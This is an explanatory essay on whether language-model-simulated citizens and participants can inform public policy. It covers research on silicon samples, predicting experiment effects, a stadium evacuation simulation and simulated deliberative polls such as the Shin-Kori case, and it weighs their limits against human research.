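*The illusion of artificial inclusion* (2024), a review led by William Agnew, examined 13 papers and three commercial products that used models in place of people or proposed doing so, according to Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Human Research Participants?* Their makers often promised greater speed, lower costs, less risk to participants and more diversity. The review accepts that technical progress could remove some of the obstacles, but makes the broader objection that substitution conflicts with the aims of representing, including and understanding people. Part of this objection concerns people's right to take part in decisions, which is separate from what the ministry can learn.

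In *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science*, Crockett and Messeri dispute the promise that simulation will bring diversity, and warn that simulated participants could lead researchers to believe their findings apply more widely than they do. For example, the ministry could simulate Deaf claimants, homeless claimants and claimants with rare diseases, then report that it had covered all these groups without hearing from anyone in them. They also told *Scientific American* that AI tools have a specific standpoint, so replacing many kinds of human thinkers with them makes false assumptions harder to spot.

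A published reply, *AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, calls their critique correct but incomplete, because models can also make it easier to do research with a wider range of people. For example, a model could interpret between an official and a claimant who speaks only Somali, so that the ministry hears from someone it might otherwise have left out.

### Rehearsing with simulated claimants

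Simulated interviews could also help officials write better questions for real claimants. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal*, asked 21 researchers to test their draft questions on simulated participants and then revise them. One researcher, who was studying how people look for health information, had planned to ask what happens before and during a search. The simulated interviews prompted her to ask about what happens afterwards too. Another, who studies why people use AI for some tasks and not others, decided to recruit people who avoid AI. Officials who rehearsed this way might notice that they have no questions for people who gave up halfway through the claim form.

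All three arguments are compatible with this use, because the ministry still interviews claimants. At least one vendor now describes its product in similar terms. Kapania and colleagues quote Synthetic Users as offering user research "without the users" in 2023, but the company now says in *We synthesize brains* that its product is not meant to replace research with real users.

It isn't yet clear how much rehearsal improves the real interviews. Zhang and colleagues examined how the researchers changed their questions, but not how real people then answered them. The improvements the researchers perceived only partly matched the changes they had made.

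Rehearsal can also hide problems. Nine of the 21 researchers were concerned that simulated interviews were too easy or lacked realistic difficulties. One who works with deaf and hard-of-hearing people said the simulated participants' language was too advanced for her to practise rephrasing questions. Another ignored a surprising theme because it came from an AI, although he might have explored it in a human interview. A third expected to go into her real interviews with preset themes in mind. The ministry could reduce that risk by talking to a few claimants before running any simulation.

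## Can a simulation predict how people will respond to a new policy?

Officials can check a simulated interview by talking to real claimants, but they can't use this method to check a prediction of how claimants will behave under a policy that doesn't exist yet. Suppose the ministry is considering a national campaign to tell people eligible for one of its benefits how to claim it. A survey can show how many people claim today and how many say they would respond to a letter, but it can't show how many people the campaign would bring in, because the campaign hasn't happened.

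A new policy can also change the behaviour that a model learned from. Suppose the benefit has a savings limit of £16,000 and the ministry wants to lower it to £6,000. Its records show that 200,000 claimants have savings between those two figures and receive £3,000 a year each. If their savings stayed the same, the ministry would save £600 million a year. But claimants chose how much to save under the old limit. If a quarter of them spend their savings down to the new limit, they will keep the benefit and the ministry will save only £450 million a year.

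### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas made the general version of this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). At the time, governments forecast the effects of their policies with large statistical models fitted to past data. Lucas pointed out that the patterns in such data come from people's decisions, which depend partly on the policies they expect. A change of policy can therefore change the patterns, and a model that fitted the old data perfectly may wrongly predict the effects of the new policy.

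The standard example is inflation. In past data, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, partly because rising prices took firms and workers by surprise. If a government relied on this pattern and accepted higher inflation to reduce unemployment permanently, firms and workers would come to expect the inflation and allow for it when they agreed wages and set prices, and unemployment would go back up.

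The same problem applies to simulated respondents, because the people who wrote their training text were living under the old rules. Language models have an advantage over the models Lucas criticised, which were limited to one country's past figures. Their training text includes many accounts of people rearranging their affairs to satisfy a rule, so a simulated claimant with £9,000 in the bank might well mention paying off a car loan early. Lucas's critique led economists to build models from things that a policy doesn't change, such as what people want, and a defender can argue that language models have learned something similar. But the ministry needs to know how many claimants would do this, and a plausible story about one claimant doesn't provide that number.

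### One take-up figure, two forecasts

Suppose 60% of the people who qualify for the benefit claim it. Model A assumes that the other 40% have never heard of it. Model B assumes that they know about it but refuse to claim out of shame. Both models fit the data exactly, but they disagree about the campaign:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Why 40% don't claim | They haven't heard of the benefit | They refuse from shame |
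| Take-up today | 60% | 60% |
| Take-up after a campaign that informs everyone | 100% | 60% |

If a million people qualify, the forecasts differ by 400,000 claims. Mixtures of the two explanations also fit the current figure. If 25 of the 40 percentage points are people who haven't heard of the benefit and 15 are people who refuse it, the campaign will raise take-up to 85%. The current figure is therefore compatible with any result from 60% to 100%. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning the available evidence fits several theories and can't show which is true.

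A silicon sample doesn't solve this problem, because the mix of reasons simulated non-claimants give for not claiming depends partly on what people have written about the subject. People who feel ashamed of claiming sometimes write about it, but people who have never heard of a benefit can't write about not claiming it. The ministry would learn more by writing to 500 randomly chosen non-claimants and counting the claims, because model A predicts 500 claims and model B predicts none.

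*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) explains why a good fit can't prove a model true. The paper is about models of natural systems, such as groundwater flow. These systems are open, which means that modellers never know everything that affects them and have to fill the gaps with assumptions. Two models with different assumptions can produce the same output, and errors in one part of a model can hide errors in another. A correct prediction gives a model only partial support, because the assumptions may fail when conditions change. A benefit system is also open. A newspaper story about fraud or a new charity helpline could change who claims, and neither appears in the take-up data.

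### Predicting the results of experiments

Researchers can at least check whether models predict the effects of smaller changes. In a survey experiment, they randomly assign people to read different messages and compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, differences larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the messages. Researchers can then run the same experiment on simulated readers and compare the effects.

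In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (2024), Lippert, Dreber and colleagues had language models forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. GPT-3.5's correlation was only 0.07.

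In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with nationally representative samples of Americans. They gave it profiles of invented participants along with the messages and questions from each experiment. To predict an effect, they subtracted the average simulated answer in one condition from the average in another. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones.

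*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, published in its final version in *Nature* in July 2026, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4's predictions were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. The correlation between predicted and actual effects stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted online by the model's knowledge cutoff, so GPT-4 can't simply have memorised the results. This is some of the strongest evidence that a simulation can predict reactions to something new, at least to a new message in a US survey.

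The correlation was lower in a further test on 15 megastudies, which compare many treatments at once, but still similar to that of expert forecasters. Part of the drop may be because variations on the same idea are harder to rank than treatments with very different effects. If a set of treatments differed half as much and the model's errors stayed the same size, a correlation of 0.85 would fall to about 0.63. A ministry choosing between six drafts of the same letter should therefore expect a lower correlation than the headline figure.

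*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) looks at behaviour outside surveys. It describes a system that predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments, which test changes in everyday settings, and was right 78% of the time. The system was less accurate on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. These topics matter for social policy because, for example, shame about claiming a benefit depends largely on social norms. The experiments came from well-known economics papers, so the model's training data may have included some of the results.

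Further training on people's answers in past experiments could improve a model's predictions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on individual answers from a collection of 210 experiments with about 400,000 participants. On experiments left out of the training, their best model matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than the same model without this training. They propose using the method to screen hypotheses before running experiments on people.

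### Right order, wrong size

GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects in the 70 experiments, by a factor of about two according to QUT. This is compatible with a high correlation, because correlation measures whether larger predictions go with larger effects and ignores the scale. Suppose the ministry tests three letters to people who don't claim:

| Letter | Real rise in claims | Simulated rise |
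|---|---|---|
| Plain reminder | 1 point | 2 points |
| States how much the reader could get | 2 points | 4 points |
| Offers help with the form | 3 points | 6 points |

The correlation here is 1.0, so an official who only wanted the best letter would choose correctly. But if a letter must raise claims by at least 4 points to cover its cost, two of the letters would appear worth sending on the simulated figures, when none of them is.

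*KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a report on the study in the German newspaper taz, notes that human forecasters tend to exaggerate effects too. Combining the model's predictions with human forecasts gave more accurate results than using either alone.

The right factor for scaling down simulated effects depends on the model, so the ministry can't rely on halving them all. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) simulated an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some participants also saw an AI-generated label assessing each headline's accuracy. The first column below shows roughly how much of the variation in ratings the labels accounted for. The second shows how much higher people rated headlines that favoured their own political side than those that favoured the other. The third compares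 the labels' effects on people and on the model, broken down by headline, political group and label.

| | Variation due to labels | Own-side advantage, points | Correlation with effects on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.3% | 0.50 | |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.1% | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.8% | none | 0.72 |

GPT-5.2 did well on all three measures. The labels accounted for over 50 times as much variation in Llama's ratings as in people's. The correlation was still 0.72, so someone who looked only at that might have thought Llama was nearly as good as the others. Llama is a very small model that few researchers would choose for serious work today.

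### Effects that people don't show

In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, the largest replication of published experiments, Cui and colleagues (2024) repeated 156 experiments from psychology and management with three models. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, such as a message making readers more generous on average, but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, where an effect depends on something else, such as the reader's age. Interactions matter to a ministry because a letter that works on average may put off the people who most need the benefit. The simulated effects were also two to three times the size of the human ones.

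Hoq and Weninger note that the models in these replications also produced statistically significant effects where the original studies had found none. This makes the high replication rates less impressive. Suppose 90 of 100 published experiments found the expected effect and ten found no effect. A model that always produced the expected effect would replicate all 90, but it would also wrongly predict an effect for the ten treatments that didn't work.

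Flattening is one possible cause of these false effects. Suppose a letter raises people's willingness to claim from 5.0 to 5.1 on a ten-point scale. If real answers have a standard deviation of 2 and each group contains 200 people, the standard error of the difference is 0.2, so a rise of 0.1 could easily be chance. If simulated answers have a standard deviation of only 0.4, the standard error is 0.04, and the same rise is statistically significant. Researchers can also simulate as many readers as they like, and with enough of them even a trivial difference becomes significant. The ministry would therefore need to compare the size of a simulated effect with human results, because its statistical significance is almost no evidence about real claimants.

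### What the prompt leaves unsaid

*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) identifies another problem. When researchers change the treatment in a prompt, they may also change the model's assumptions about anything the prompt doesn't mention.

Suppose the ministry wants to know whether more people would claim a benefit if it paid £80 a week instead of £20. In a real trial, it would randomly assign people to one of the two amounts and give everyone the same form. In a simulation, it would change the amount in the prompt and might not mention the form. But higher-paying benefits often have longer forms, so the simulated answers for £80 may reflect a longer form as well as the higher payment.

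Write $t$ for the amount, $u$ for the unstated circumstances and $y$ for a decision to claim. The trial measures

$$\sum_u P(y\mid t,u)\,P(u)$$

while the simulation produces

$$\sum_u P(y\mid t,u)\,P(u\mid t)$$

The simulation differs from the trial only in that the circumstances depend on the amount, which can hide a large effect. In the invented figures below, the trial uses the long form for 10% of people at both amounts, while the model assumes a long form 10% of the time at £20 and 70% at £80.

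| | £20 a week | £80 a week | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with a short form | 60% | 80% | +20 points |
| Claims with a long form | 30% | 50% | +20 points |
| Claims in the trial | 57% | 77% | +20 points |
| Claims in the simulation | 57% | 59% | +2 points |

Gui and Toubia demonstrated the problem by simulating how demand for products changes with price. Their simulated results were implausible when compared with a real experiment. The same problem may help explain why Brand and colleagues' simulated high earners preferred more expensive laptops, since a high price suggests a good product.

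A ministry could state the length of the form in both prompts, but it can't list everything that matters, and mentioning the form may lead the simulated claimant to give it more weight than a real one would. Gui and Toubia conclude that better training data can't fully solve the problem, because the prompt itself is ambiguous. They had more promising results when they told the model about the experiment's design, for example that the amount varied at random. Researchers usually hide the design from human participants, so the best procedure for simulated participants may be different.

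### Tenants and energy renovation

In *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agents*, Xia, Horian and colleagues (2026) try to predict how Dutch tenants would respond to plans to make their homes more energy-efficient. They reasonably assume that people who like a plan may still not act on it because of the effort involved. For example, one tenant can easily find reliable advice and fill in the forms, while another with the same income and opinions can't.

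The researchers had survey answers from 1,068 tenants. They gave each simulated tenant one of seven descriptions of what might put the tenant off, such as "Financially Alarmed", and one of five descriptions of benefits the tenant might value. They also prompted the model to reason briefly about burden, uncertainty and personal gain before answering. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo and two small models, which they also trained on about a fifth of the attitude answers. The models predicted the remaining answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

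Xia and colleagues report the first three rows below. The last row, calculated from their distribution of answers, shows the score for answering "neutral" every time.

| | Average error | Exactly right | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo without the descriptions | 1.48 | 25% | 68% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with descriptions and reasoning | 1.03 | 31% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 0.87 | 36% | 78% |
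| "Neutral" every time | 0.91 | 36% | 73% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo did clearly better with a description of the obstacles, but its average error was still larger than that of always answering "neutral". The best trained model was only slightly better than always answering "neutral". All the models are old or small, so a current one might do better.

The bigger limitation is that the study compared simulated answers only with survey answers. A typical question was how much the tenant cared about a warmer home in winter. The researchers did not vary a subsidy or a rent guarantee, or check whether any tenant agreed to a renovation. The results therefore don't show how tenants would respond to a new policy.

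The descriptions can also build in an answer to the ministry's question. An analyst who describes the 40% of people who don't claim a benefit as "uninformed" will get something like model A's forecast for the campaign, while one who describes them as "ashamed" will get something like model B's. To find out which description is right, the researchers would have to change something for real people. For example, a housing association could offer help with the paperwork in randomly chosen buildings, then compare how many tenants there agreed to a renovation with the simulation's prediction.

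### Emptying a stadium

The other project came closer to real decisions. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes 16 months of work with five officials who handle emergency planning and crisis communication at a US university. The first simulation showed 100 students spreading rumours online after an official announcement. The officials thought the subject was important but didn't trust the simulation, because much of the real conversation takes place in private channels and nobody could check it.

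They switched to the university's graduation ceremony, held every year in a stadium where the officials can watch people leave. The first version of the simulation had 500 students, and a later one had 3,000. In May 2025 the researchers attended the real ceremony and found that more than half of the crowd were family or friends, whom they had left out. The worst congestion occurred where students went to find their relatives. The final version therefore had about 13,000 agents, including students, relatives and the volunteers who direct the crowd. GPT-4.1 controlled their decisions and messages, and a program with fixed rules moved them around the stadium.

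The officials judged that the simulation matched an ordinary exit, which takes about 20 minutes. They then used it to explore emergencies such as severe weather and a bomb threat. Moving the volunteers made little difference to the simulated evacuation. In the severe-weather simulation, opening an unused exit in the north-west corner cut the time for 80% of the crowd to leave by 23%. One official suggested another exit behind the stage, but it did worse in the simulation and they dropped it.

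The officials decided to train volunteers to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones, and to use different procedures for different kinds of emergency. The north-west exit went to a formal feasibility review. Li and colleagues had thus produced a simulation that officials used, which they say earlier projects of this kind had not done.

However, the researchers could compare the simulation with only one real event, and it was calm. They had also revised the simulation after watching the May ceremony, so its agreement with that ceremony is weaker evidence than a successful prediction of the next one would be. They acknowledge that fear and uncertainty may change how people behave in an emergency, and that they didn't test whether the new procedures make anyone safer.

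Li and colleagues describe how the officials trusted the simulated emergencies because they trusted the simulated ordinary exit. This step needs care because different explanations can fit the same observed time, a problem called underdetermination. A normal exit might take 20 minutes because the gates are too narrow, or because people stop to take photographs and look for their relatives. If the gates are the cause, a new exit will help in a storm, but if photographs are the cause, it will help less because people may leave much faster in a storm anyway. The 23% saving therefore applies to the simulated crowd, and the real saving could be much larger or smaller.

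### Rehearsing a policy

The best argument for simulations like this is that they can be useful even if their forecasts are wrong. A theatre company rehearses to find problems, such as an actor who can't reach the door in time, rather than to predict how many people will laugh. Similarly, officials can use a simulation to find problems they hadn't thought of, then check each one against what they know.

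This happened several times in the stadium project, often because the simulation was wrong. One official saw that all the simulated students moved at the same speed and asked about people with disabilities who would need the exit with a ramp. Another noticed that the students had no families, and a colleague added that relatives who don't know the campus meet at landmarks such as the goal posts. None of the officials had mentioned families or landmarks when the researchers first asked what the simulation needed. One official said that in ordinary planning exercises, where staff discuss an emergency around a map, everyone imagines a "blank human" who behaves like everybody else.

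Rehearsing a policy in simulation requires much weaker evidence than forecasting its effects. Suppose a simulated claimant receives the ministry's letter, takes it for a scam and throws it away. To justify changing the letter, officials only need to decide that this could happen and that adding a way to verify the sender would be cheap. They don't need to know whether 2% or 20% of people would throw it away. If the problem turns out not to exist, they have lost an afternoon's work. But officials who used the same simulation to forecast the campaign's cost would need that percentage, and their estimate of the number of claims could be wrong by hundreds of thousands.

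Oreskes and her colleagues also thought models were most valuable for exploring questions and challenging existing ideas, because nobody can prove a model true. When a simulation is used this way, a rehearsal without problems is weak evidence that the policy is safe, because simulations tend to leave out the rare behaviour that causes many emergencies. A realistic display can also make officials too confident. Li and colleagues noticed this in early versions of their simulation, where the agents behaved plausibly but the stadium lacked important details, so officials couldn't easily tell which results to rely on.

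They suggest that simulations are most likely to be worth the effort where officials can watch a routine version of the event, change the procedures and discuss the results in practical terms. Hospital beds during a predictable busy season would qualify, while long-term adaptation to climate change probably would not. For the ministry, processing benefit claims would be a better candidate than the national campaign, because staff can see every month how many forms come back incomplete and can change the form themselves.

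The stadium project doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the simulation. The officials spent months discussing the graduation ceremony with three researchers and supplied many of the missing details from their own experience. Another team might have remembered the families by walking through the stadium with a checklist. Li and colleagues recommend testing whether volunteers who train with the simulation act differently in drills. Comparing them with volunteers who spent the same time on ordinary planning exercises would show whether the simulation added anything.

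## Can simulated citizens show what real citizens would conclude after discussion?

Few parents have weighed help for younger children against help for older ones, so a survey about the child benefit plan would mostly record first reactions. The ministry might prefer to know what parents would think after hearing both sides and discussing them with other parents. A deliberative poll can measure this, but it takes far more time and money than an ordinary survey. Some researchers have therefore tried to simulate the discussion as well as the participants.

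### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* explains that organisers survey a random sample of the public and then invite them to meet for a weekend. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, discuss the subject in small groups with trained moderators, and put their groups' questions to competing experts and politicians. At the end, they answer the original survey again.

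An ordinary poll estimates what people think now, when most have little reason to study the policy, while a deliberative poll estimates what they would think if they had the chance to learn about and discuss it. The answers can be very different. Before a 2009 deliberative poll in Poznań, Poland, 27% of participants wanted the city to finance its football stadium, and afterwards only 7% did. At a 2010 event in London, support for making MPs and officials disclose all their communications with lobbyists fell from 89% to 59%.

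A useful simulation would have to predict the second figure in each pair. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for this in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. The agents, which are simulated respondents that take turns in a discussion, must start with the opinions of the population they represent, including the differences between groups. They must then change position because of what other agents say. Jang and colleagues tested six models against both conditions, mainly GPT-6 Sol.

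### The wrong starting opinions

To test the first condition, they used 640 personas of South Koreans, balanced by sex, age, education and region, each with a written life story. Every persona chose between two positions on eight policy questions from national surveys. These are some of the results for GPT-6 Sol:

| Position | Real Koreans | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the environment, even if growth slows | 68% | 90% |
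| Enforce environmental law more strictly, rather than rely on voluntary efforts | 54% | 43% |
| Support families through tax benefits, rather than cash | 56% | 11% |
| Promote flexible work for parents, rather than raise the cap on leave pay | 61% | 100% |

Across all the demographic groups and questions, the average gap was 29 points. The personas also agreed with each other far more often than real people did. On three environmental questions, Jang and colleagues gave them the original questionnaire, which asks for a first and second choice from a longer list. Two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people.

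A discussion also depends on which groups hold which views. Jang and colleagues made 110 comparisons between groups, such as whether older people favour strict enforcement more than younger people do. The personas matched the direction of the real difference in 49 comparisons, reversed it in 51 and showed no difference in 10. On enforcement, real people aged 60 and over were slightly more supportive than the youngest adults, but personas aged 60 and over were the least supportive age group. A simulated debate between generations on that question would have assigned some arguments to the wrong age groups.

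More detail about each persona didn't solve the problem. The average gap per question was 41 points with no persona, 30 with four demographic facts and 31 with the full life story. The other five models had gaps of 23 to 31 points.

### Changing sides without hearing anyone

For the second condition, Jang and colleagues put agents in groups of six, with three on each side of a question. In each of three rounds, every agent received the full transcript and spoke once. Agents also reported their positions in a private survey before the discussion and after each round.

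The transcripts looked like real deliberation. Two other models scored them and rated 94% of turns in the last round as responding to a specific earlier point, up from 70% in the first. Agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first turn and had given 4.1 by the end. Between 35% and 50% of agents changed sides.

To find out whether the discussion caused those changes, the researchers ran a control called a sealed monologue. The same agents spoke the same number of times, but each could see only its own earlier turns. If agents had been persuading each other, taking away the other agents' words should have changed where the groups ended up. The table shows how many of the six agents held the first position at the end, from a starting point of three:

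| Question | Discussion | Sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|
| Environment or growth | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Adapting to climate change or changing energy sources | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| Tax benefits or cash | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Childcare or the school curriculum | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Strict enforcement or voluntary efforts | 2.50 | 1.95 |

In five of the six models, discussions and monologues led to nearly the same positions on average. Most groups moved to the side that most personas had chosen in the survey. On climate policy, for example, 97% of personas had put adaptation first, so the researchers had to use some of the rare dissenters to balance the groups. Nearly all of these dissenters switched to adaptation, whether or not another agent argued with them. This suggests that the model's general leaning determined the outcome.

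The other agents had a small effect. Switching from monologue to discussion changed a group's final count by about a third of an agent more than rerunning the same monologue did. Most of this effect came from the question about enforcement, the only one on which the personas were fairly evenly divided.

A single line in the first-turn prompt reminding agents which side they had chosen had a far larger effect. With it, the share of GPT-6 Sol agents changing sides fell from 48% to zero, and in the other models it fell to 15% or less. Real participants usually know their own opinion when they arrive, so the version with the reminder is arguably more realistic, but in that version almost no agents are open to persuasion.

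People also change their minds by thinking alone, and Jang and colleagues had no human version of the monologue. A forecast needs only the right final percentages, however the agents reach them, though a ministry would still need evidence that those percentages are right. To find out how a different briefing or mix of participants would affect the outcome, the ministry would need agents that respond to each other.

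### The Shin-Kori reactors

A real deliberative poll from 2017 provides a check on those percentages. South Korea had suspended construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and a state commission asked a panel of citizens whether to finish them. *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (The Diplomat, 2017) reports that the commission interviewed about 20,000 people by phone and invited 500 to take part. They received a 70-page sourcebook and met for a final three-day session that October. According to Participedia, the sourcebook included a chapter from each side. *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project* (Jung, 2017) reports that 471 people voted and 59.5% of them chose to finish the reactors.

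Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the records of real people who had answered the first phone survey. They chose records that matched the panel's initial opinions, sex and age. Each agent's profile gave the person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their view of the reactors. The agents answered the survey, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, answered again and then held discussions in groups of six. The figures show support for finishing the reactors among those who chose a side:

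| | At the start | After reading | After discussion | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

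After discussion, all six models produced a majority for abandoning the reactors, the opposite of the real panel's decision. Their errors ranged from 10 to 29 points. An official who had relied on an ordinary survey and assumed that discussion would change nothing would have been wrong by about two points. That assumption would have failed badly in Poznań, but here it was much more accurate than any of the simulations.

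These percentages leave out the undecided members of the real panel, whose share fell from 35.8% at the start to 3.3% by the end. Counting everyone, support for finishing the reactors rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for abandoning them rose from about 28% to 39%. When Jang and colleagues gave the agents an "I reserve judgment" option, the share choosing it at the start ranged from 11% to 67%, depending on the model. Most of the simulations were therefore also wrong about how many people were undecided at the start.

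The agents predicted differences between groups better than in the eight-question test, possibly because their profiles now included a political party. When two real groups differed by more than five points, the models got the direction right in at least 17 of 21 comparisons. But their estimates of support within each group were off by 10 to 32 points on average.

Jang and colleagues also gave each agent the same argument against its position but changed the label saying who had made it. With GPT-6 Sol, 18% of agents changed sides when the label named another participant, 34% when it named an expert, 75% when there was no label, and 93% when the label presented the argument as the agent's own last turn. No people took this test, and some might also trust an expert more than a stranger. But if agents give so little weight to other participants, a discussion between them can't show much about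 how citizens persuade each other.

All six models could state the panel's real decision when asked directly, so the errors don't come from ignorance of the result. Giving the reactors a fictional name brought no model more than two points closer to the panel. Telling agents the real person's first answer brought the final figures closer, to between 43% and 54%, but mainly because agents adopted the side they were given. Agents whose own answer after reading had differed from the real person's still finished on the real person's side at least 88% of the time.

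Unlike the real panel, the simulated agents had no experts to question and no moderators, and they read only two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each. A fuller simulation might come closer to the panel's final views, but it wouldn't correct the opinions the agents held before reading anything, which ranged from 29% to 89% in favour.

Discussion can also lead a panel to a conclusion outside the choice it was given. Power Magazine reports that 53.2% of the panel wanted South Korea to rely less on nuclear power, even though a majority wanted to finish these two reactors. A simulation limited to whether the reactors should be finished or abandoned couldn't have predicted that combination.

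### Republicans and Democrats after a briefing

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, found similar faults using data from America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 registered US voters. They gave simulated voters a balanced briefing and compared their answers before and after it with those of the real participants. Five questions were about people's views of the opposing party, such as whether its supporters were thinking clearly. On these questions, real participants became an average of 0.21 points less hostile on a scale from 0 to 10.

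None of the five models matched the change in hostility among real voters. Hostility rose by 0.50 points with GPT-5.1 and barely changed with DeepSeek V3. With the other three, it fell by 1.0 to 1.4 points, five to seven times the drop among real voters. All of these models are fairly old, and the comparison is uneven because the real voters had also met and talked to their opponents.

A control experiment also showed that at least some of the simulated drop in hostility had nothing to do with the arguments. Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with Wikipedia articles on subjects such as pasta and chess. Hostility then fell by 0.75 points with both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, over three times the change among real voters who had taken part in the whole event.

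Letting the agents discuss the material made the simulation more accurate with GPT-5.1 and less accurate with Gemini. The rise in hostility with GPT-5.1 shrank to 0.17 points, while Gemini's exaggeration of the human change grew from 6.5 times to 18 times. A ministry would need data from a real deliberative poll to know which effect to expect.

### Agents that speak for real people

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026, mostly from Google DeepMind) starts with real people's views instead of guessing them. Each agent interviews one person about a policy, then argues on that person's behalf in a discussion with other agents. Another agent drafts the policy and revises it as the discussion goes on.

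The researchers first tested the system on simulated people, who drafted rules for large groups of AI agents. In all 1,000 discussions, the simulated people agreed at the first opportunity. To create disagreement, the researchers switched to dividing a budget between four priorities. In nearly 6,000 further discussions, participants had more influence on the final budget if they spoke later in the round, or if their instructions told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative.

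The researchers then recruited 746 Americans, each of whom tried three procedures and rated how satisfied they were out of 10:

| Procedure | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| The person joins a discussion with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| The person's agent joins the discussion instead | 6.9 |
| One AI model interviews the person and writes the policy | 6.1 |

Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between using the single model and taking part directly, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% figure is based on a longer satisfaction questionnaire, while on the ratings in the table, the agents closed only a little over half of the gap.

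These results show how people felt about the procedures, not whether the agents reached the conclusion people would have reached. The other four members of each group were simulated, so no procedure included a discussion between several humans. Taking part directly changed people's own budgets slightly more than sending an agent did (15.4 points compared with 13.9). One participant complained, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled". A person taking part directly could have pushed back or been persuaded.

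This paper recommends using the agents to extend people's input to more discussions than they could attend, including technical or confidential ones. It doesn't claim that the agents can replace the public, although Anthis also led the best-known defence of simulated respondents. Whether people can properly delegate a public decision to such agents is a separate question.

### Helping real people deliberate

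AI can also support a discussion in which people still form and express their own views. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a mediator called the Habermas Machine with 5,734 participants. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One model drafts many group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses those predictions to choose the best ones. The members then rank these drafts themselves and criticise the winner, and the mediator revises it.

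The mediator therefore simulates its users' preferences, but the users see the result and can correct it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* adds that the second model, a small one trained on participants' own rankings, did better than a large general-purpose model. Participants preferred the mediator's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Groups that used the mediator also became less divided, unlike groups without one.

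Participants in this system never talk to each other directly, so they have less chance to build trust. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* also notes that the revised statements gave minority views more weight than their numbers justified. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that a system built to find consensus may work against the purpose of deliberation. People still have to read, write and come back for each round, which *Habermolt* (2026) identifies as the main obstacle to involving many more of them.

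Talking to a language model isn't a substitute for talking to other citizens. *DeliberationBench* (2026) studied 4,088 conversations between people and language models on questions from earlier deliberative polls. On the questions from America in One Room, people's opinions became more spread out after these conversations, whereas the original event had brought them closer together.

### Using simulated discussion to find arguments

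Jang and colleagues see more promise in using simulated discussion to collect arguments, which doesn't require the agents to hold opinions in the right proportions or persuade each other. By the end of the debates, about three-quarters of the GPT-6 Sol agents had given reasons for both sides. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) similarly recommends simulated debates as a cheap way to explore arguments before involving real participants.

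For the child benefit plan, officials could run a simulated discussion and list every reason that comes up. The list might include the claims that older children eat more and that childcare costs most before children start school. Officials could check each claim and use the list to write the briefing for a real deliberative poll. They shouldn't treat the number of simulated agents who gave a reason as a measure of public support, because the agents are a poor sample of parents.

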